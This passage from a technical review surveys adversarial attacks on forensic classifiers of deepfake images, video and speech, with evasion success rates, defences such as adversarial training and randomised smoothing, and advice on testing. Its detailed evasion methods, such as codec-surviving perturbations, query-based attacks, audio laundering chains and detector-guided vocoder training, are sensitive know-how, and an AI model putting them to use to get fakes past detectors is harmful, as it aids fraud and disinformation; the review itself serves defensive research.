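A forger who uses the newest image generators may not need an attack. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested four general-purpose vision-language models on synthetic legal evidence, such as fake receipts. On average they caught 5.9% of the fakes made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image, and the best model caught 14%. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) found that other classifiers, both commercial and research, were worse at recognising images from multimodal language models than images from diffusion models. Retraining the research classifiers on the language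 models' images often raised their accuracy above 95%.

Carlini and Farid pointed out in 2020 that someone who needs only a plausible fake portrait can keep uploading different ones until the classifier misses one. If the classifier catches 90% of fakes, that takes ten attempts on average. If it catches only 5.9%, the first attempt nearly always succeeds.

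## Forensic classifiers of video and speech

Video and speech go through more processing than still images before a forensic classifier scores them. A program has to find the face in a video, and compressing a recording discards detail that a perturbation may depend on. The best-known attacks on video classifiers date from 2021 and were designed to survive this processing. Tests on speech have since grown much larger, but most use attacks that were not tailored to the classifier being tested.

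### From frames to a verdict

The video classifiers in the 2021 studies look for swapped or re-animated faces. A face tracker finds and crops the face in each frame, and an image network scores the resized crop as real or fake. The video classifier then combines the scores from all or a sample of the frames into one verdict.

Because of this last step, an attack need not succeed on every frame. Suppose a program averages the scores of ten frames, each 0.9, and labels the video fake if the average is above 0.5. If the attack lowers six of the scores to 0.1, the average falls to 0.42 and the video passes, although four frames still score 0.9.

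The attacker alters only the cropped face and pastes it back into the frame. A video can have thousands of frames, so the original Carlini–Wagner attack is too slow to be practical. Saving the result also compresses every frame again, which may erase the perturbation.

### Perturbations that survive a video codec

In *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2021), Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues attacked two networks that score single frames, XceptionNet and MesoNet. They used 70 test videos from each of four face-manipulation methods. They minimized Carlini and Wagner's logit-difference loss, with κ = 0, using iterated gradient sign steps of one brightness level and changing each pixel by at most 16 levels.

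Against XceptionNet, the average change was only 0.004, or one intensity level, so a single attack step was apparently enough for most frames. A perturbation this faint is easily lost in compression. The share of frames that passed as real fell from 99.9% to 58.5% after MJPEG compression, which stores each frame as a JPEG.

A second version of the attack uses expectation over transformation, averaging the loss at each step over 12 random transformations that blur the face, add noise, shift it, or shrink and enlarge it. None of these is compression, but Hussain and colleagues assumed that a perturbation that survived them would also survive a codec, and it mostly did.

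They also ran a black-box version of each attack, which estimates the gradient by querying the classifier for its probabilities. The attacker queries it with the frame plus a pattern of random noise, then with the original frame minus the same pattern, and compares the two results. If the probability of "real" is 0.12 with the pattern added and 0.08 with it subtracted, the pattern gets a positive weight. The weighted average of many patterns approximates the gradient.

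The table shows the share of frames classified as real before and after MJPEG compression. The last column is for a network from the third-placed entry in the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a competition to recognise face-swap videos. This network takes seven frames at once.

| Attack | XceptionNet | MesoNet | Seven-frame network |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 99.9% → 58.5% | 98.2% → 92.7% | 100% → 77.7% |
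| White-box, random transformations | 99.9% → 98.2% | 99.7% → 99.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Black-box | 94.7% → 63.7% | 85.9% → 78.2% | 88.0% → 24.4% |
| Black-box, random transformations | 96.2% → 83.9% | 86.4% → 78.3% | 88.2% → 51.0% |

The random transformations account for only part of the improvement in the second row, because they also led to larger perturbations, averaging 0.013 on XceptionNet instead of 0.004. When Hussain and colleagues compared the two white-box attacks on XceptionNet at the same perturbation size, 0.008, the plain attack kept 74.7% success after compression and the attack with transformations kept 85.0%. Doubling the plain attack's perturbation from 0.004 to 0.008 had therefore helped more than adding the transformations did.

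H.264, the usual codec for shared video, compresses across frames as well as within them. Under heavy H.264 compression, the white-box attack with transformations still succeeded on 80% of frames against XceptionNet and 91% against MesoNet. The black-box attacks were tested only against MJPEG compression.

These success rates include frames that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. MesoNet's accuracy on unaltered videos was only 77% to 90%, depending on the manipulation method. The black-box attacks also needed many queries, averaging 985 per frame, or 2,153 with transformations. At 30 frames per second, a ten-second clip would need roughly 300,000 queries, or 650,000 with transformations.

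### Transfer between competition winners

A video service can stop that kind of attack by limiting queries and hiding its scores. Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, therefore tested whether perturbations transferred between four networks from the competition's top three entries. The entries used three different face trackers, which crop the same face differently, so a perturbation tuned to one crop may be misaligned in another. To compensate, the researchers applied random shifts, resizing and noise during the attack.

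They attacked 100 fake videos to make them pass as real and 100 real ones to make them look fake, and counted only videos that the network had first labelled correctly. Every attack succeeded on 100% of videos against the network it was made for. These are the average success rates on the other three:

| Network attacked | Plain attack | With random transformations | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
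| EfficientNet-B7, Selim Seferbekov | 52% | 75% | 76% |
| EfficientNet-B7, NTech Lab | 70% | 83% | 84% |
| XceptionNet, Team WM | 13% | 43% | 53% |
| EfficientNet-B3, Team WM | 20% | 43% | 59% |

Differences between face trackers were not the main obstacle to transferring an attack from one network to another. Team WM's XceptionNet and EfficientNet-B3 shared a tracker, yet the plain attack on the XceptionNet fooled the EfficientNet-B3 only 12% of the time. The two EfficientNet-B7 networks used different trackers, but the attack on NTech Lab's version fooled the other on 94% of videos.

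The universal perturbation is a single pattern that anyone can add to the face in every frame. Neekhara and colleagues trained separate patterns for "real" and "fake" on 100 other videos. Each pattern could change pixels by up to 40 levels and was more visible than the per-frame attacks, whose limit was 16.

They did not test whether any of these perturbations survive compression, so the transfer rates may be lower for videos on a social network. The rates may be higher for attacks that use several source networks, since each attack here used only one, and attacks on several image classifiers together have transferred more reliably. The targets were also weak before any attack, with AUCs of about 0.72 on the competition's test set. Both 2021 studies show that the face-swap classifiers of that period were easy to evade, but their results are a poor basis for estimating the error rate of a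 current classifier on video generated from scratch.

### What changes with speech

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of air-pressure values, usually 16,000 per second in this research. AASIST and RawNet2, two common forensic classifiers of speech, take four seconds of audio, or 64,000 values, as input. Other classifiers first convert the waveform to a spectrogram, which records the strength of each frequency over time. This conversion is differentiable, so an attacker can still compute gradients with respect to the waveform.

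Pixel distances have no good equivalent in sound, because the same small change can be inaudible under a loud vowel but an obvious hiss in a pause. Researchers therefore ask listeners to rate the altered speech, estimate such ratings with a program, or check whether a speaker-verification system still matches it to the known speaker's voice.

A narrowband telephone call carries 8,000 samples per second, which cannot represent any frequency above 4,000 hertz. The call removes anything an attacker added above that frequency, along with any traces of synthesis in that range.

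Most speech studies report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings flagged as fake. At that threshold, a classifier with an EER of 10% catches 90% of fakes and flags 10% of real recordings. The EER is 0% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing. Researchers find the threshold using the correct labels, which a user doesn't have.

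Ordinary processing can push the EER close to that of guessing, so a forger who can rely on this kind of laundering has little need for a gradient-based attack. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026), AASIST's EER rose from 1.7% on the clean 2019 test data to 23.7% on the 2021 data without a codec, and to 46.7% when those recordings had also passed through a telephone network. Neural codecs, which rebuild the sound with a neural network, can raise the EER even further. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that they raised one classifier's EER from 1.0% to an average of 51.2%.

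### The adversarial attacks in ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges for classifiers of synthetic speech. ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, was the first to include adversarial attacks. Its evaluation set contains 16 types of fake, seven of them made by applying an adversarial filter to speech from an ordinary synthesiser or voice converter (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025).

Two filters, Malafide and Malacopula, account for all seven. Malafide replaces each sample of the waveform with a weighted sum of the samples around it, using 1,025 weights. The organisers adjusted the weights by gradient ascent so that AASIST scored the fakes as more real. Malacopula filters both the waveform and its powers, such as its square and cube, to bring a fake closer to the target speaker's voice, so it attacks speaker verification rather than forensic classification.

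Only four of the seven attacks include Malafide, so the other three did not target a forensic classifier. *Malacopula* (2024) reports that AASIST easily detected the Malacopula filter's output, and that estimated speech quality fell from around 3 or 4 to between 1 and 2 on a five-point scale.

The challenge had a closed condition, which restricted entrants to the supplied training data, and an open one, which allowed large speech models trained on other recordings. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in the challenge summary for *ASVspoof 5*, give these EERs over all types of fake together:

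| System | EER |
|---|---|
| RawNet2, baseline | 36.0% |
| AASIST, baseline | 29.1% |
| Best closed entry | 8.6% |
| Best open entry | 2.6% |

The overall EERs do not isolate the effect of the adversarial filters. To measure it, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) use minDCF in the results paper for *ASVspoof 5*. minDCF is the lowest value, over all thresholds, of 1.9 times the false positive rate plus the share of fakes missed. It is 0 for a perfect classifier and 1 for one that labels everything real.

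Among the better half of entries in the closed condition, adding Malafide to one synthesiser's speech raised the cost substantially. Malacopula did less harm, and for the top entry the cost fell on two of the attacks that used it. In the open condition, the adversarial attacks were still somewhat harder to detect than the others, but the gap was much smaller. The hardest fakes to detect in that condition, with a cost of 0.33, came from YourTTS, a freely available synthesiser, with no adversarial filter.

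The filters were a mild test, partly because the organisers trained Malafide against AASIST alone and then left it fixed, which made it a transfer attack from a single source for nearly every entrant. A filter with 1,025 weights also gives the attacker far less freedom than a separate change to each of 64,000 samples. Longer filters allow more freedom, but *Malafide* (2023), which introduced the method, found that they distorted speech so much that speaker verification stopped accepting the voice. With 257 weights and direct access, the filter raised the EER of a combined verification and forensic system to 11.2% when the forensic part was AASIST, but only to 1.6% when it was built on a large pretrained speech model.

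The distinction between fakes labelled adversarial and those labelled ordinary was also not sharp, because the organisers let the synthesiser suppliers score their output on substitute classifiers and adjust their systems over several rounds. Three of the five suppliers raised the substitutes' error rates this way.

At least one recent classifier has scored far better on the same data. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's report on its own classifier, gives an EER of 0.14% and a detection rate of at least 99.9% for fakes made with either filter. But the filters predate the classifier, and nobody adapted them to it. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall EER of 3.6%, which is higher than the best open entry's. Its EER was 5.0% on one Malacopula attack and 7.7% on plain YourTTS.

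A change of test data can affect error rates more than either filter. When the organisers retested four of the five best open entries on older collections, EERs rose from 3% to 4% to above 10% in all but one case, and reached as high as 27%.

### Attacks fitted to a speech classifier

Two studies from 2026 adapt the attack to its target. One is *Proteus*, in which Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) try to fool the classifier sold by their company, Resemble AI. They search for chains of everyday audio changes, such as codecs, noise, echo and simulated internet calls. One search method tries combinations systematically, and the other learns by trial and error which change to try next. Some chains reliably reversed the classifier's verdict while leaving the speech intelligible and the speaker recognisable. The company then retrained the classifier on what the search had found.

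Proteus needs no gradients and adds no specially computed noise, so it is closer to an automated search for laundering than to PGD. Its success is still informative because the target is a commercial product and the search tried only everyday changes, not stronger attacks.

The other study, *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), builds the attack into the synthesiser. It retrains the vocoder, the component that produces the final waveform, with the loss of one or more forensic classifiers added to the training objective. Every recording the vocoder makes is then adversarial from the start, much like the images Carlini and Farid generated by altering StyleGAN's input. Listeners rated the speech as better than before the retraining, so the attack avoids the loss of quality that limits filters. Hussain and colleagues had warned in 2021 that forgers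 could train video generators in the same way.

### How the evidence compares with images

The evidence against forensic classifiers is strongest for images. Researchers have attacked old and recent designs, with and without access to the model, after simulated social-media processing, and on commercial services. Direct attacks on video classifiers were just as successful, and one study tested them with real codecs, but the targets are several years old and the transfer attacks were not tested under compression.

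Speech has the largest common test, ASVspoof 5, with 542,086 fakes, but its attacks are the weakest relative to its size. Low error rates on it are good evidence that current classifiers recognise those particular synthesisers and filters, but little evidence of how a classifier built on a pretrained speech model would perform against an attacker who can compute gradients through it and change every sample. Image classifiers have repeatedly failed against such attackers.

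## Defences that survive strong attacks, and their use in forensic classifiers

Most of the defences described so far only made adversarial examples harder to find. Two methods have done better. Adversarial training makes them rarer within a chosen limit, and randomised smoothing can prove that an image has none within a certain distance. Researchers developed both for ordinary recognition tasks, and adversarial training has worked much less well on forensic classifiers.

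### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier against it. Suppose one set of parameters gives an average loss of 0.1 on unaltered images and 5.0 on their worst-case altered versions, while another gives 0.4 and 0.9. Adversarial training favours the second set because it minimises the worst-case loss, whereas ordinary training favours the first for its slightly lower loss on unaltered images.

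Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD. On CIFAR-10, PGD starts from a random point within 8 brightness levels of the original image and takes seven steps of 2 levels. Training then updates the network's weights on the altered image, and PGD attacks the updated network the next time the image comes up. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the altered images as ordinary training data. Its conditions don't strictly hold for these networks, but the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

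The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on fast gradient sign examples with the same perturbation limit, it learned to handle the narrow range of examples that attack produces but had no robustness to PGD.

Adversarial training withstood adaptive attacks because it does not interfere with the attacker's gradients. The finished network has the usual layers, with no rounding, randomness or long loop to bypass. The original CIFAR-10 results are consistent with useful gradients. A longer attack did more damage, with accuracy at 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. Accuracy was 46.8% under PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss. The black-box attack, which used examples transferred from a separately trained copy, was weaker than the white-box attacks and left accuracy at 64.2%. AutoAttack, published three years later, lowered accuracy only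 to 44%.

The method lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. It also requires about eight times as many passes through the network, because seven attack steps precede every weight update. The network also has to be large. When Mądry and colleagues trained small MNIST networks against PGD, some ended up giving every image the same label, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training.

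Adversarial training also protects only against roughly the perturbations used in training. Changing a single colour value by 100 levels gives an L2 distance of only 0.39 but far exceeds an L∞ limit of 8 levels. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just above the limit used in its training. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites later work in which the protection mostly failed to carry over to other types of attack. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) still describes adversarial training as the standard approach and lists the same drawbacks.

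### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g. To label an image, g makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that with two classes, no perturbation with an L2 length below R can change that label, where

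R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the majority label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 when p is 0.5, 1.28 when p is 0.9 and 2.33 when p is 0.99.

The proof shows that, for a given p, the easiest f to attack is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation and lies at distance R from the image. Once the perturbation moves the image past that boundary, more than half of its noisy copies get the other label. Any other f with the same p is at least as hard to attack, so the guarantee holds for networks of any size and design.

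In Carlini and Farid's 2020 attack on a forensic classifier, an L2 change of 0.1 cut the true positive rate to 0.1%. To illustrate how smoothing could help, suppose σ is 0.05 and f labels 99% of the noisy copies of a fake image correctly, a figure that is assumed and not measured. Then R is 0.05 × 2.326, or about 0.116, so an L2 change of 0.1 could not change the smoothed classifier's label for this image. At least 63% of the noisy copies would still be labelled fake.

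Even if the assumption held, the certificate would not cover the attacks that matter in practice. One-level changes to colour values survive saving to a file. In a 224 by 224 image, making such changes to only 1% of the values gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.15. Changing every value by 8 levels, the usual limit in later studies, gives a length of about 12. Certifying that distance with p at 0.99 would require a σ of 5.2, about five times the whole range from black to white.

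Certification is also slow, because estimating p takes many samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, or nearly 13 days for 10,000. Certifying small distances takes fewer copies. If every copy gets the same label, 688 are enough to show with the same confidence that p is at least 0.99. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still calls the method the state of the art in certification and says it usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of copies.

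Accuracy falls as the noise increases. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled 67% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 49% were both correctly labelled and certified to a distance of 0.5. With σ = 1, it labelled 44% correctly, and 12% were both correctly labelled and certified to a distance of 3.

### Would faint traces survive the noise?

Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on ordinary recognition tasks, where a dog's shape remains visible through heavy noise. A forensic classifier may rely on traces far fainter than the noise, which at σ = 0.05 typically changes each colour value by about 13 levels.

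A classifier can detect even a faint trace under noise if conditions are favourable. Suppose a generator adds the same pattern to every fake, and the classifier is given both the pattern and the image without it. If the pattern has L2 length t, the best possible accuracy on noisy copies is Φ(t/2σ). At σ = 0.05, 99% accuracy requires a length of 0.233, which averages 0.15 levels per colour value. The classifier can detect such a weak pattern because it combines evidence from 150,528 values. Real traces vary between images and generators, and the classifier doesn't have the image without them, so they would have to be much stronger to be detected as accurately.

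Some forensic classifiers tolerate noise better than others. *Forgery-aware Adaptive Transformer for Generalizable Synthetic Image Detection* (2023) added Gaussian noise to each test image with a probability of 50%. Three forensic classifiers then had accuracies of 69.1%, 82.6% and 88.0%. Since only about half the images were noisy, the effect on those images must have been larger. The severe processing tested by Mavali and colleagues included noise with σ = 0.1. It left two convolutional classifiers close to guessing but hardly affected one built on CLIP's final features. CLIP therefore looks like the better starting point for smoothing. Training f on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues did, might also help.

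*Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) proves an upper bound on the AUC of any deepfake classifier whose verdicts rarely change when Gaussian noise is added to its internal features. Because the noise is added to features rather than pixels, the theorem does not directly limit a smoothed classifier, but it describes a similar trade-off.

### Hardened forensic classifiers

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, applied adversarial training to classifiers of synthetic faces. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied it to five classifiers of face swaps and similar manipulations. Mavali and colleagues replaced CLIP with RobustCLIP, a more robust version. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, tested both approaches and proposed TRIM, a defence that needs no training.

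The table gives one result for each. Figures are accuracies unless marked as AUC, and the last column shows whether the researchers computed the attack on the complete, defended classifier.

| Defence | No attack | Under attack | Attack | On the defended classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ProGAN images (Zhang and colleagues) | 50.6% | 44.2% | AutoAttack, 8/255 | yes |
| Adversarial training, five face collections (Sun and colleagues) | 83–100% | 71–100% | PGD | yes |
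| Adversarial training, face manipulations (Serrano and colleagues) | AUC 0.95 | 98.9% | PGD and two others, 9/255 | no |
| RobustCLIP (Mavali and colleagues) | AUC 0.84 | AUC 0.72 | Transfer with random transformations, 8/255 | no |
| RobustCLIP, ProGAN images (Zhang and colleagues) | 81.0% | 2.1% | AutoAttack, 8/255 | yes |
| TRIM, ProGAN images (Zhang and colleagues) | 98.9% | 90.7% | AutoAttack, 8/255 | no |

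Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of adversarial training on four classifiers. Most of the resulting networks did little better than chance, even on unaltered images. One built on CLIP kept 95.5% accuracy on unaltered ProGAN images, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. The same kind of network, a ResNet-50, did not collapse when the researchers trained it adversarially to tell dogs from cats.

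They attribute the collapse to features of altered and unaltered images becoming entangled, but this describes the failure more than it explains it. A simpler explanation may be that the permitted perturbations were larger than the traces of alteration. If a fake differs from some plausible photograph by at most 16 levels at every pixel, an attacker who can change each by up to 8 levels can make them identical, and no classifier can then label both correctly. This problem doesn't arise between photographs of dogs and cats, which differ by far more than 16 levels.

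The success of Sun and colleagues fits this explanation. Each of their collections contained only real or only synthetic faces, so a network could do well by recognising the collection, perhaps from its framing or sharpness. They also trained a ResNet-50 on one real and one synthetic collection. Adversarial training cut this network's accuracy on unattacked photographs in CelebA, a different collection of real photographs, from 94.4% to 1.6%, so it called almost every one synthetic. On pictures of things other than faces, the adversarially trained network tended to give the same answer every time. Adversarial training also raised the training time from 3.3 hours to 15.

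Serrano and colleagues found almost no loss of AUC on unaltered images, but they made all their test attacks on the original classifiers, before the hardening. The 98.9% therefore measures resistance to old adversarial examples and not to new ones. It also depends on having trained with the same three attacks. When they trained with the other two and tested with PGD, the attack succeeded 29.7% of the time. On Celeb-DF, a collection absent from the training data, the average success rate rose from 53% before the hardening to 59% after it. (These rates include images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway.)

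### A more robust CLIP

RobustCLIP is CLIP retrained so that its features stay nearly the same when an image changes slightly. Its two versions were trained for changes of up to 2 and up to 4 levels. Mavali and colleagues kept RobustCLIP fixed and trained only a single linear layer on top of it, which avoids the computation that adversarial training requires.

The 4-level version lowered the AUC on unaltered images from 0.91 to 0.84. Under the strongest transfer attack, at 8/255, its AUC was 0.72 in the paper's table and 0.76 in its text, compared with almost zero for ordinary CLIP. At a false positive rate of 5%, the defence caught only 54% of fakes without an attack and 30% under attack. Mavali and colleagues present it as a preliminary demonstration, not as the best available defence.

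The direct attacks by Zhang and colleagues were much more damaging. PGD at 8/255 cut accuracy on ProGAN images from 81.0% to 3.4%, and AutoAttack cut it to about 2%. The claim that the defence holds up to 8/255 is therefore true only for attacks crafted against other classifiers. RobustCLIP might still withstand direct attacks at 2/255 or 4/255, the strengths it was built for, but these tests did not cover them.

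The same classifier kept 77% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, probably because the search stopped too early or used too small a value of c. Robustness cannot explain the result, because PGD had already found adversarial examples close to nearly every image and the Carlini–Wagner attack has no distance limit.

### Changing the verdict instead of the network

TRIM leaves the classifier unchanged and is designed to detect when an attack has fooled it. It measures the entropy of the two output probabilities, which is low when the classifier is confident. If the entropy is outside a set range, TRIM reverses the verdict. Otherwise it blurs, crops and sometimes flips the image, and reverses the verdict if the output changes too much.

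Zhang and colleagues tested TRIM with two attacks they call adaptive: PGD limited to one level and the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0. TRIM kept between 58% and 99% accuracy. Both attacks are milder versions of standard ones, chosen to make the classifier's output less extreme. Neither includes TRIM's checks in its loss or averages over the random processing.

The reversal rule also appears to create a weakness. A forger could alter a fake to make the classifier even more certain that it is fake. Once the entropy falls below the lower limit, TRIM reverses the verdict to "real". Neither of the two attacks uses this method.

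Sun and colleagues combined adversarial training with DIRE, a method that adds noise to an image, regenerates it with a diffusion model and classifies the difference between the two versions. Accuracy under attack was close to 100% on all five face collections. But their published training procedure computes the perturbation without passing the gradient through the regeneration step. On one collection of non-face images, accuracy rose from 57% without an attack to 99% with one, so the attack must have been weak, since an attacker could have done better by leaving the images unchanged. Demchenko and colleagues evaded related methods by attacking the reconstruction step directly.

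Diffusion purification fails in forensics because it regenerates the image before classifying it, which probably erases the traces of synthesis or adds its own. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it left the four classifiers with 50% to 67% accuracy on unaltered images.

Another option is to certify real photographs instead of flagging fakes. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, certify an image only if a generator cannot reproduce it closely. They set the threshold so that the method wrongly certifies at most 1% of generated images. A stricter threshold, set using attacked images, kept the error rate within that limit under adaptive attacks with bounded perturbations. The same kind of perturbations reduced the accuracy of all twenty ordinary forensic classifiers they tested to below 2%.

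This is the best result against adaptive attacks among these forensic defences, but it applies to very few photographs. Of 3,000 images from Reddit, a generator from 2022 failed to reproduce 1,116, while generators from 2024 failed to reproduce only 55 to 79. The method can therefore authenticate only 2% or 3% of such images, and the share is falling as generators improve. Hashmi and colleagues also note that the guarantee does not cover arbitrary transformations of the image.

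### Is it enough to hide the model?

Because direct attacks are so effective, a company might rely on keeping its classifier private. Secrecy helps, especially when the classifier is already robust. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell only from 87.3% without an attack to 86.0% on adversarial examples made using an ordinarily trained network of the same design.

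The evidence is against relying on secrecy alone to protect forensic classifiers. Transfer attacks defeated the 2020 classifier and greatly weakened the commercial service HIVE. Serrano and colleagues found that PGD examples made on one unhardened classifier fooled the others 89.8% of the time when the images came from the same collection. Eddoubi and colleagues found that an attack made on a single badly chosen substitute can fail completely, but a forger can attack several substitutes at once.

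Keeping a classifier secret also protects it less when its main component is public. The result for RobustCLIP in the study by Mavali and colleagues came from attacks developed against classifiers that did not use it. A forger who suspected that a service relied on RobustCLIP could download it, train a linear layer on top and attack that copy. This would probably succeed more often than the transfer attacks but less often than the direct attacks, which reduced accuracy to 2%.

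## How a forensic classifier should be tested

Many attacks on forensic classifiers change an image too slightly for anyone to notice. A real forger seldom has to be so careful, because the people who see a fake usually have no original to compare it with. Testers should choose attacks based on what a forger can actually do, and choose which error rates to report based on how often fakes occur.

### What a forger can do

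Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could compute a subtle pattern of stickers, but could also knock the sign over. They classify attackers by what they are free to submit, and four of their categories fit forgers:

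| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with changes nobody can see | None that they found convincing |
| A given image with any changes that preserve its content | Someone spreading an intimate image of a particular person |
| Any image with the required content | Someone who wants any objectionable picture to get past a filter |
| Any image that looks real | Someone who needs a portrait for an invented account |

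Carlini and Farid agree that forgers have more freedom than their own attacks allowed. They note that ordinary laundering, such as resizing or recompression, often lowers the true positive rate by more than ten percentage points. A forger can also keep uploading different fakes until one passes. If the true positive rate is 90%, this takes ten attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success is 65% after ten uploads and 90% after 22.

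These figures assume that each upload has an independent 10% chance of passing. In practice, a classifier might catch every fake from nine generators and none from a tenth. Its average would still be 90%, but a forger using the tenth generator would succeed on the first upload. The odds also change if the service bans an account after catching one fake, because each account then gives the forger only a one-in-ten chance of success.

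The simplest attack is to submit unaltered inputs until one gets through, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. A defence can make this attack easier by lowering accuracy on unaltered inputs. For example, RobustCLIP missed nearly half of the unaltered fakes in the test by Mavali and colleagues, so an attacker would need about two uploads on average to get one through.

### Does success under tight limits carry over?

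Carlini and Farid still consider invisible perturbations worth testing. The requirement that changes be invisible tightly restricts the attacker, they argue, so a classifier that fails under it is likely to fail even more easily under looser restrictions.

This is sound if the attacker's knowledge is fixed. An attacker who may change an image in any way may also change it invisibly, so the best attack under the looser rule must do at least as well as the best invisible one.

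The argument fails when the freer attacker knows less. One-level changes to every pixel defeated the classifier by Wang and colleagues, but compression and blurring hardly affected it. A forger who can only recompress a file cannot use a perturbation that can only be computed with the classifier's parameters. The argument also fails if the service's processing erases the perturbation, as rounding erased the smallest ones in 2020.

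A classifier that resists invisible changes can still fail on visible ones. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they let the background pixels change by any amount but kept the digit legible, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the network, typically caused an error within six tries. A test with small perturbations can therefore expose a weak classifier, but passing it does not show that a classifier is fit for use against forgers, who may add a border, a filter or a caption.

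### Who moves first

If forgers commit to a method before the defender trains a classifier, the defender has a large advantage. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any method that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of fakes. The defender can collect samples and train on them. If the defender trains the classifier first, forgers can design fakes around it, and they need only one approach that works.

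Carlini and Farid think the order in which forger and defender act depends mainly on the time-scale. A forger can respond within hours or days to a classifier already in use, but over months or years the defender learns the forger's techniques and can find old fakes. The classifier by Wang and colleagues became accurate on images from diffusion models after it was retrained on such images. This supports the claim about the defender, at least for fakes that nobody had altered to evade the classifier.

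Detecting a deepfake late may be of little use, however. Carlini and Farid put the half-life of a tweet at minutes. The UK's Electoral Commission is developing a system to notify candidates of significant deepfakes within three hours of posting (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). Its chief executive cited a fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election that appeared to show a candidate withdrawing. Even three hours could be too late to stop such a video from spreading.

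Testers should freeze a classifier that screens uploads and then let attackers try to evade it. They can train a classifier that searches an archive on fakes made with known methods, then test it on older fakes, whose makers could not have studied it. Those makers may still have altered their fakes to evade an earlier classifier, so the test should include transferred attacks.

### Base rates and thresholds

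A flag means little without knowing how common fakes are. If p is the share of fakes among all items, then

share of flagged items that are fake = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With 1% fakes, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, this is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. The table keeps the TPR at 90% and varies the other two:

| Share of fakes | FPR 5% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
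|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

Research test sets are often half fake, as in the first row. In a service that screens ordinary uploads, the share of fakes is probably much closer to that in the last two rows.

AUC hides this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no service could use. Suppose one classifier scores 90% of fakes above every real photograph and cannot distinguish the other 10% from real ones. Its AUC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. A second classifier, also with an AUC of 0.95, scores 90% of real photographs below every fake and cannot distinguish the other 10% from fakes. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches about 90% of fakes and the second only 10%.

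According to the US standards agency NIST's overview *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), some experts consider AUC and accuracy the wrong measures because false accusations can do serious damage. Some studies instead report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.01%.

Testers also have to fix the threshold before the attack. Suppose every real photograph scores below 0.3, every fake scores 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. If an attack lowers every fake to 0.4, the classifier misses them all. Its AUC is still 1 and its equal error rate is still 0, because neither measure depends on the threshold in use. A tester who moved the threshold to 0.35 after the attack could also report that the classifier caught every fake. A service could not do this without knowing how far the forger had lowered the scores, and a forger who knew the new threshold would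 lower them further. Defenders may use attacked images to choose a threshold, as Hashmi and colleagues did, provided that the test then uses new attacks.

### Real images as targets

Making a fake image pass as real and making a real photograph look fake are separate attacks, usually with different motives. A forger has no control over other people's photographs, and someone trying to discredit a genuine photograph doesn't need to alter any fakes. Altering both the real and the fake images in a test set and reporting one AUC, as in the main RAID results, mixes the two threats.

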